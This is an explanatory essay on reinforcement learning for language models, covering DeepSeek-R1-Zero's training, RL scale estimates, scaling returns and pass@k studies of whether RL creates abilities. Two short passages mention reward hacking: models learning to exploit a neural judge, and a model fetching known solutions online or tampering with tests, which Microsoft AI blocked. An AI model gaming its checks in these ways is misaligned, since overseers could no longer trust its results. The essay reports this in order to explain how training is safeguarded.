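DeepSeek-R1-Zero was pretrained before RL, although its name recalls AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games. "Zero" means that there was no supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and RL. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published later that year, RL began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

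Each update of the model followed the same steps:

1. The model received 32 questions in mathematics, code or logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. It made 16 attempts at each question.
3. A program scored every attempt by checking the answer or testing the code. A second reward, with equal weight, checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the right places.
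4. Training worked out each attempt's advantage within its group of 16, with the formula that Microsoft AI also uses, and made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

If two of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 are formatted correctly, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. DeepSeek did not use a separate neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that a model tends to learn to exploit such a judge during long training runs.

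Two further terms keep the updates under control. For attempt $i$, the quantity that training increases is

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage, and $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Once a good attempt has become more likely by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, raising its probability further in the same update doesn't increase the objective. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from a reference copy. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates, so the model could move far from its starting point.

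After 10,400 updates, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. Its responses grew steadily longer, up to thousands of tokens, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this style of reasoning after pretraining.

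R1-Zero's gains were uneven. DeepSeek later trained R1, which also learned from supervised examples and models of human preference, and the two models can be compared on the same tests.

| Test | R1-Zero (%) | R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 12.2 | 53.3 |
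| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was about as good as R1 at questions with a single correct answer but much worse at following users' instructions. It also mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. Neither model could use tools such as a search engine. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence that reward can greatly improve reasoning, but it provides little evidence about general agency, which also requires acting over many steps in an environment.

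It also started with a lot of relevant material. DeepSeek says the pretraining data contained so much mathematics and code that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and RL could identify the good ones. DeepSeek did not deliberately add text from other models, but some web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

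To test whether R1-Zero had merely picked up its reasoning from such pages, DeepSeek-AI applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the same AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version. So RL can develop this kind of reasoning without outputs from an earlier reasoning model. But Qwen2-Math-7B specialized in mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with little or no mathematical pretraining.

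### The same rewards on different base models

DeepSeek's early failures show how much the base model matters. Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried RL on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek concludes that RL needs a base model of sufficient capacity. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, despite being the same size as the smaller model that failed, which suggests that suitable pretraining can partly make up for smaller size.

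RL may not be the best way to improve a base model, even one that responds to it. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by RL for more than 10,000 updates and reached 47.0% on AIME. It then trained a model of the same size without RL, to predict answers written by the stronger model R1, and reached 72.6%. But R1 needed RL to produce those answers, so the result does not show that prediction alone is enough.

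In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used identical RL to train two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

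The researchers attributed the gap to four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these habits before RL, and Llama mostly did not. The researchers then gave Llama different kinds of extra training and repeated the RL.

| Llama's extra training before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
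| Examples with blank or meaningless reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Solutions that show all four habits | As good as Qwen, or better |
| Wrong solutions that show the same habits | The same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical web pages selected for these habits | As good as Qwen |

The most informative result is that Llama gained as much from wrong solutions as from correct ones, so it had lacked a way of working through problems. This fits Karpathy's idea that the useful part of pretraining is the procedures a model learns, not the facts. Gandhi and colleagues explain the result by noting that RL can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. A model that never goes back to correct a mistake can't be rewarded for doing so.

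The last row of the table is a small case of mid-training, and it shows that this stage can determine how much a model improves from a fixed amount of RL. NVIDIA's improvement on software repairs after mid-training is consistent with this. But the result doesn't establish a permanent limit. The models were small and played a single arithmetic game, and they trained for only 250 steps, compared with 10,400 updates for R1-Zero. With far more attempts, Llama might have developed the habits by itself. Larger models don't necessarily have them, either. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the four habits than its smaller relative but still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

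### A proposal to pretrain with reward

If RL depends so heavily on what comes before it, a better starting point should produce better results. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, accept this but argue that predicting text is the wrong way to provide one. Most text records conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model trained on "3 × 4 = 12" may learn to recall the answer or exploit a superficial pattern, whereas one trained on "4 + 4 + 4 = 12" has a better chance of learning the method. They suspect that pretraining leaves models with shallow habits that later RL can't fully undo, so they propose starting with reward instead.

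Han and colleagues' main analogy is the step from AlphaGo, which began with human games, to AlphaZero, which did not. Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a 9 × 9 board because DeepMind had changed several things at once. One agent learned only from reward, while others first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned from reward with a penalty for moving away from what they had imitated. The reward-only agent won 66% of its games against the agent with a penalty of 0.1, 92% against the one with a penalty of 0.5, and all of its games against an agent that only imitated.

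The experiment shows more clearly that the penalty hurts performance than that human data does. Han and colleagues accept that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same standard. But they argue that language models need a penalty because RL would otherwise train them to produce gibberish that happens to earn reward. R1-Zero casts doubt on this argument. Its penalty was a hundredth of the weaker one in the Go experiment, yet its reasoning, though sometimes hard to read, was far from gibberish. The two settings differ enough that the penalty sizes are only roughly comparable.

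Han and colleagues also tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. They take this as a sign that models don't learn general methods from text. But in the harder language, o1 copied a string correctly 95% of the time, while no other model exceeded 9%. OpenAI had trained o1 by pretraining and then RL, the order that is supposed to trap a model. Even so, o1 almost always failed to sort five items, so the criticism was reasonable for the models of early 2025.

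A further experiment trained Qwen 1.5B on questions about which vectors are at right angles. RL alone raised accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. Supervised training on answers without reasoning, followed by RL, lowered it to 80%, even though the model got every training question right. This supports DeepSeek's decision to skip supervised examples, at least when the examples leave out the reasoning. The experiment doesn't test the main proposal, because both versions began with a pretrained model.

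Han and colleagues used a pretrained model because they consider it infeasible to train a language model from scratch by RL. A network that chooses at random among 40,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token sentence about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. They suggest starting with logic games that use a much smaller set of symbols, and gradually making the games harder and the set larger. Developers would then keep the middle layers, which Han and colleagues expect to contain the reasoning, and retrain the input and output layers for language. Knowledge would be stored in a separate memory that the model learns to search.

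AdA makes the first half of this plan look feasible, since reward in an artificial world taught it a general way to learn new tasks. The second half is much less certain. Han and colleagues point out that pretraining on code seems to help with language, but this is still prediction of something people wrote. They admit that badly chosen games could restrict a model as much as text does, and that collecting experience during training takes a lot of resources. Their plan would also eventually bring in human language, so it would only test whether prediction has to come first. Ineffable Intelligence is attempting the harder test of whether an agent can do without human knowledge.

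## How large reinforcement learning has become

LeCun's cherry analogy was a prediction about RL's share of training, and how well it has held up depends on how that share is measured. RL still appears to be a small part of training when measured in tokens. It used about 5% as much computing power as pretraining for DeepSeek's first reasoning models, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in July 2025 that its RL had reached the scale of pretraining. RL can also account for most of a model's score on particular tests. It took R1-Zero from solving about one contest problem in six to solving more than three in four.

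### Measuring MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 and described its training in unusual detail. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

| Stage | Tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 trillion | 8,192 GB200 |
| Mid-training, first phase | 3.4 trillion | 8,192 GB200 |
| Mid-training, second phase | 150 billion | 4,096 GB200 |
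| Largest RL job | Not disclosed | 4,864 GB300 |

Microsoft AI gives no token count for RL, but its settings allow a rough estimate. Each update trains the model on up to 12,000 rollouts. If the average rollout has 10,000 tokens, an update covers 120 million tokens, close to the 134 million in a pretraining update. But pretraining took about 224,000 updates, while the RL runs took thousands. If the RL runs totaled 10,000 updates, they would have covered 1.2 trillion tokens, or 4% of the pretraining total. With an average of 50,000 tokens per rollout, the share would be 20%. The average length and the number of updates are guesses, but both would have to be extreme for RL to match pretraining in tokens.

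Comparing computing power could give a very different answer. Microsoft AI says the pretraining run lost 51 hours to overhead such as crashes, slowdowns and repeated work, and that the other 90% of its running time was productive. That implies about 459 productive hours on 8,192 chips, or 3.76 million chip-hours. The largest RL job would have had to run for 773 hours, about 32 days, to use as many. Microsoft AI hasn't disclosed how long that job ran, and its *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives no training time. A month is plausible for a run of thousands of updates with rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens, but so is a much shorter time. RL may therefore have used about as many chip-hours as pretraining, or only a fraction as many.

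RL uses so much computing power per token because the model has to generate its own training data. Pretraining text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a document at once, but in RL it has to generate them one at a time. In Microsoft AI's largest job, 4,096 chips generated rollouts and 768 updated the model. The model also generates many tokens that it never trains on, because it attempts each problem 16 times and the software drops the problem if too few or too many attempts succeed.

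Chip-hours overstate the amount of computation in RL, because chips run further below their peak speed when generating text. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5–20% of their peak in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. Microsoft AI measured about 20% in pretraining. If its RL ran at 10%, each chip-hour of RL would have involved half as many calculations as a chip-hour of pretraining, ignoring differences between the two kinds of chip.

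Even a complete record of chip-hours would not settle how much of the training to count as RL. When an RL run crashed, or when a better base model became available, Microsoft AI collected about a million successful rollouts from the run. It trained a model that had only been through mid-training to predict them, and then resumed RL from there. It used much the same procedure to combine its three specialists into one model, which then had only a light round of RL. The released model therefore learned, through next-token prediction, much of what earlier models had learned through RL. Counting only its final round of RL would make RL look tiny by leaving out the earlier RL that produced the rollouts.

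### Disclosures and estimates

Few developers publish even this much. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate the share for two that don't, Google and Alibaba. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

| Date | Model | Size relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
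| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 | About 5.5% of chip-hours | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| First half of 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% of computing power, for all post-training | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale" | Stated by xAI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of the cost, for all post-training | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
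| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen models | About 5% of computing power, for all post-training | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 59% as many chips in the largest RL job, for an unknown time | Disclosed by Microsoft AI |

DeepSeek's first figure is the most exact. It reported that training R1-Zero and R1 from their base model took about 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000, while pretraining the base model had taken about 2.66 million chip-hours. Its figure for V3.2 isn't quite comparable because it covers everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, but the two figures suggest that spending on reinforcement learning roughly doubled relative to pretraining within a year.

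xAI's statement would be the clearest break with LeCun's picture, but it is also the hardest to check. It appeared in a product launch and came without a count of chip-hours or calculations. Kourabi and Patel's estimates are informed guesses by outsiders. They think that Google increased the share for Gemini 3 but that it remained small compared with other leading laboratories. So the evidence supports a wide range, from a few percent to something like parity, and the developers with the heaviest RL have published the least.

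### The cost of making tasks

Developers also have to build RL tasks, each with a way to check the result, and counts of tokens or chips don't include this work.

To create programming tasks, Microsoft AI started from 102 million proposed changes to public software projects. Only 4.87 million included tests and linked to a report of the problem. Software agents then tried to rebuild each project as it stood before the change, and checked that its tests failed without the programmer's solution and passed with it. This left 265,617 tasks. For mathematics and science, Microsoft AI assembled more than 5 million problems from sources such as textbooks, academic papers, forums and competitions.

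Microsoft AI also had to stop the model from collecting rewards without doing the work. Because the projects were public, the model could look up the programmer's solution online or find it in the project's saved history. It could also interfere with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before scoring each attempt.

Other developers buy many of their tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, more than 35 companies sell training environments. A working copy of a website, such as a food delivery site, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Doctors, lawyers and accountants write the tasks for professional work and the criteria for grading them. Developers can reuse an environment for later models, so they don't have to pay for it again with every training run.

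The choice of tasks matters because the gains from RL may not spread far beyond them. Microsoft AI trained its model to repair software but not on tasks designed around operating a computer through text commands. The model scored 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, about 7 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests the use of text commands, about 19 points behind. The model did have some skill with text commands, which Microsoft AI attributes to generalisation from its broader agent training, but the larger gap is what one would expect if RL helps most with the tasks it directly trains. The comparison is loose because Anthropic tested its own model and may have trained it differently in many ways.

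Microsoft AI also observed that including mathematics and science problems in training helped the model with software and tool use, but training on software and tools neither helped nor harmed its answers to mathematics and science questions.

### Returns to more RL

Microsoft AI describes its gains from RL as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of training yields roughly the same improvement. Amodei reports the same pattern at Anthropic. Steady gains therefore require rapidly increasing amounts of training. If going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds five points, the next five points take another 2,000 steps, and the five after that take 4,000 more.

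Microsoft AI's curve may also overstate the returns to computing power. During the mathematics and science run, the company raised the limit on a rollout from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so later steps probably used more computing power than earlier ones. It also switched the run to newer base models, so some of the improvement may have come from better pretraining.

Toby Ord is more pessimistic about returns. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns from two ways to use more computing power on a reasoning model, training it longer by RL and letting the finished model write more before it answers. He takes these returns from charts that OpenAI published for o1. In an online version, *How well does RL scale*, he reads from one chart that 100 times as much RL raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. The other chart shows that 100 times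 as much computation during answering raised it from about 20% to 80%.

RL therefore added about half as many points for each tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80% would take about four tenfold increases (10,000 times as much RL) instead of two (100 times). The 10,000 figure is a rule of thumb, since the exact readings from the o1 chart give a factor closer to 4,000. OpenAI's chart for o3 supports it, with an increase from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

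Ord argues that developers could afford such increases only because they began with so little RL. The table shows how the combined cost grows if RL starts at 5% of the cost of pretraining and repeatedly increases tenfold while pretraining stays the same.

| RL, as a share of pretraining | Combined cost, with pretraining as 1 | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | |
| 50% | 1.5 | 43% |
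| 500% | 6 | 300% |
| 5,000% | 51 | 750% |

The first tenfold increase is cheap, the second quadruples the cost, and most projects could not afford the third. If Ord is right, much of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 came from cheap increases that are no longer available. Further gains would have to come mainly from letting models write more each time they are used, which adds to the cost of every request.

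Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra thinking is often the cheaper way to improve its performance, and that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of long outputs. But RL also enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models couldn't do however long they thought. Comparing RL with longer thinking on a test where both can raise scores leaves out that benefit.

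Epoch AI mainly objects that Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the charts have too few points to judge a slope well. OpenAI also had little reason to make its early RL efficient, because RL was then a small part of the total cost. Methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI cites one study in which a newer recipe improved scores more than twice as fast as GRPO, the group-comparison method behind R1-Zero, though at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3.

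That study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing ways of doing RL. They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the score after using an amount $C$ of computing power, $R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

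For example, suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between them after 10,000 chip-hours, with $B$ at 1. It would score about 24% after 1,000 chip-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add about 16 points, so the gains look log-linear between 1,000 and 100,000 chip-hours. The third adds only about 3 points.

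The middle of such a curve doesn't show where the ceiling is, so the log-linear gains at Microsoft AI and Anthropic are compatible with either a long further climb or an approaching limit on a particular set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices of method raise the ceiling, while others mostly change how quickly the model approaches it. A larger base model also had a higher ceiling. They could predict the later part of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its earlier part. Such predictions are useful to developers, but they cover scores on problems like those in training and don't forecast general agency.

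RL could grow large even if its returns are low. The supply of human text is limited, and some skills are hard to learn from text, such as recovering from one's own mistakes hours into a task. A developer might use most of its computing power for RL because those skills can't be learned another way, even if using the same power for pretraining would do more for the abilities that both methods can improve.

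The falling price of using a model also weakens Ord's conclusion about cost. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that reaching a given level of ability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third. Part of the trend comes from training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, so the cost of RL on one model can be spread over many.

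### Gains on one base model

The best way to measure RL's contribution would be to keep the base model the same and increase the training that follows. According to the analysts Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI came close to doing this. They report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that its progress over 18 months came entirely from post-training and more RL. This is their account, not a disclosure by OpenAI.

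If it is true, the gains were large. GPT-4o was a chatbot that answered immediately. By the end of the period, experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human professional's about 71% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Many of these tasks take a person several hours. That would be strong evidence against the idea that RL makes only a minor difference to what a model can do, whatever its share of the tokens.

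Even if a newer model shared its original pretraining with an earlier one, that wouldn't show how much of its gain came from reward. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, and Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI feeds data from its RL programmes back into mid-training, which improves performance in all areas. The newer model may therefore have learned much more by prediction since its original pretraining. Newer models also write far more before they answer, so part of the gain comes from computation at the time of use, although RL taught them to use that computation well.

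OpenAI may have kept the old base model because it had problems with pretraining, rather than because better pretraining had stopped helping. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI had such problems and has since fixed them, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs in the same period. OpenAI's progress would therefore show that a developer can make a lot of progress with an old base model, but not that this is the best way to use its computing power.

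Experience at Cursor, which makes programming software, suggests that the two methods reinforce each other. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how the company took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further to predict text that was mostly code, and then applied large-scale RL. The better the model became at prediction, the better it performed after RL. This fits with Khatri and colleagues, who found a higher ceiling with a larger base model.

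When two parts of training make each other more effective, the share of resources each uses doesn't show how much it contributed. LeCun can therefore be right about their proportions even if optimising for long-term goals is fundamental to agency.

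## Whether reward training creates abilities or selects them

RL can use a lot of computing power and raise a test score by many points without creating the ability the test measures. The base model may already solve a problem once in fifty attempts, and RL may only make that solution more common. In that case, pretraining created the ability, and reward selected it. But if RL can lead a model to solutions that the base model lacked, reward also creates abilities, as the learning conjecture requires.

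Researchers usually try to tell whether RL created an ability or selected it by giving the base model many attempts at the problems that RL seems to have taught it to solve. If one attempt succeeds, the base model could already produce the solution.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Making exactly $k$ attempts would give a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number, $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

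$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random are all wrong. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems and a model makes ten attempts at each. Before RL, it gets four right on the first problem and one on the second. After RL, it gets nine right on the first and none on the second.

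| k | Base model, first problem | Base model, second problem | Base model, average | After RL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% | 43% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 30% | 57% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

RL nearly doubles the score for a single attempt. With three attempts, the base model scores higher than the trained one because it still occasionally solves the second problem, which the trained model never does.

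### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other teams had trained by RL straight after pretraining. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. The researchers made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, starting from models that had already had some fine-tuning. The largest $k$ was typically 128, 256 or 1,024.

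The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models caught up and moved ahead as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME, even a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

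Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed both measures as training went on.

| RL updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

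Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The first claim is well supported. The narrowing may partly result from training too long on too few problems. Each update used 128 problems, so 450 updates went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and most of the later improvement didn't carry over to new problems. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms, and one of them, Reinforce++, roughly matched the base model at $k = 256$, finishing about half a point above it on all three sets of problems.

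Distillation trains one model to predict a stronger model's answers. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stayed well above its base model as $k$ increased, while the RL-trained version did not. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that current RL doesn't. Distillation is next-token prediction, so this result seems to support the pretraining-first view, although the teacher had itself been trained with RL, as in DeepSeek's own experiment with R1's answers.

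They leave open whether more RL would change the result. Raising the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32 made the trained model slightly better at large $k$, but it still fell behind the base model. They also suggest that agents might discover more if they could act, see the result and try again, instead of submitting one answer.

### Changes inside a small model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the effect of RL inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and saved 13 versions between the start and step 600. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They used the same set of features for all 13 versions, so they could follow each feature through training.

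Only about ten features changed much, mostly near the network's output. The ones that RL strengthened responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Du and colleagues artificially strengthened these features in the original model to test whether they mattered. RL had rewarded only correct answers in a required format, so the researchers scored the answers with and without the format requirement.

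| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Before RL, with the features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% |

In this short run, RL mainly taught the model to present answers it could often already work out. Some published gains from brief RL on small models may have the same explanation.

Du and colleagues then tested a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 GSM8K problems that its usual answer got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on average in a single attempt, 60% within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. So RL had not made any of these problems solvable for the first time. But they were never very hard for the base model, which was already right almost a quarter of the time.

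A good prompt can replace most of RL's effect on easy problems but much less of it on harder ones. On GSM8K, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after RL. On MATH-500, which is harder, examples raised its score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

Longer training may also have modestly improved reasoning itself. After 2,000 further steps, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This gain is suggestive at best, because the confidence intervals around similar scores in the earlier experiment were about 16 points wide. Du and colleagues interpret it as a real improvement that builds slowly after the model has learned the format.

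### Lucky guesses and rare solutions

The case for selection depends on treating pass@k as a measure of which problems a model can solve, which is risky at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer to about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues set $n$, the number of samples per problem, equal to the largest $k$, so at that $k$ a problem counts as solved whether the model was right once or a thousand times.

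They were aware of this and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, five of six did, and a seventh was unclear. But errors in reasoning are easy to miss. In one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the mistakes cancel and the final answer, 73, is right. The programming results showed the same general trend and are more reliable, because a wrong program rarely passes every test.

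The experiments are also limited by their scale. In their own run, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 450 updates. R1-Zero was nearly 100 times as large and was trained for more than 20 times as many updates.

Even a genuine solution may be too rare to be useful. Someone with an automatic checker could make a million attempts and keep the one that worked, though at 10,000 tokens each this would take ten billion tokens. Without a checker, they couldn't tell which of the million answers was right. An agent working in an office can't make a million attempts.

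Rare solutions also make it hard to distinguish selecting an ability from creating one. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. RL has only made familiar steps more likely, but the model can now complete a proof that it almost never completed before. In a strict sense, RL only reweights texts that the base model could already produce, so it is more useful to ask how rare a solution can be before RL fails to find it.

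### Solutions the base model never produced

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed puzzles that no model could have seen in pretraining. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented a written language for describing the factories and new families of puzzles. In one family, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

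Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL got nowhere without a single success to reinforce, so Sun and colleagues trained the model in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the model received partial credit for the share of tests its factory passed. It still almost never solved a whole puzzle.
2. The reward then changed to all or nothing. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

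The trained model solved the whole test set, which is strong evidence against the view that RL can only repeat solutions a model already produces at realistic sample sizes. A study that stopped after 400 steps would have reported a failure, so negative results from short runs call for caution.

On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit helped a little, but the model never solved a complete puzzle. Training first on related puzzles could replace partial credit if those puzzles involved matching patterns, but not if they involved reading the tape as a number, even though both kinds were equally difficult.

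Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could then combine features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving box, on 60–70% of new problems, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever. Results were less favourable on *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics problems from some of the same researchers. After RL, the models did well on separate skills, often scoring above 69%, but they rarely managed to combine them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

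NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) tested whether the limits others had reported came from stopping training too soon. It found that, with longer training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even after many attempts. Sun and colleagues note that the clearest gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with two-dimensional figures made of letters. They add that training on a large mixture of problems makes it hard to tell how or why such gains arose.

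In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) of University College London removed that difficulty by controlling everything the model had learned. They pretrained a small network from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols. The language has rules for replacing a string of symbols with a single symbol, and the task is to reduce a long string to its original symbol. The model may write only 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

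With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". These shortcuts were valid, and the model reused them on later problems.

The researchers compared RL with training the model to predict its own successful attempts. Training on successful attempts improved the model faster at first but then stalled, because the model also learned invalid steps that happened to appear in those attempts. RL also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them. This supports the 2026 essay's explanation of why a reward that carries so few bits can work better than imitation.

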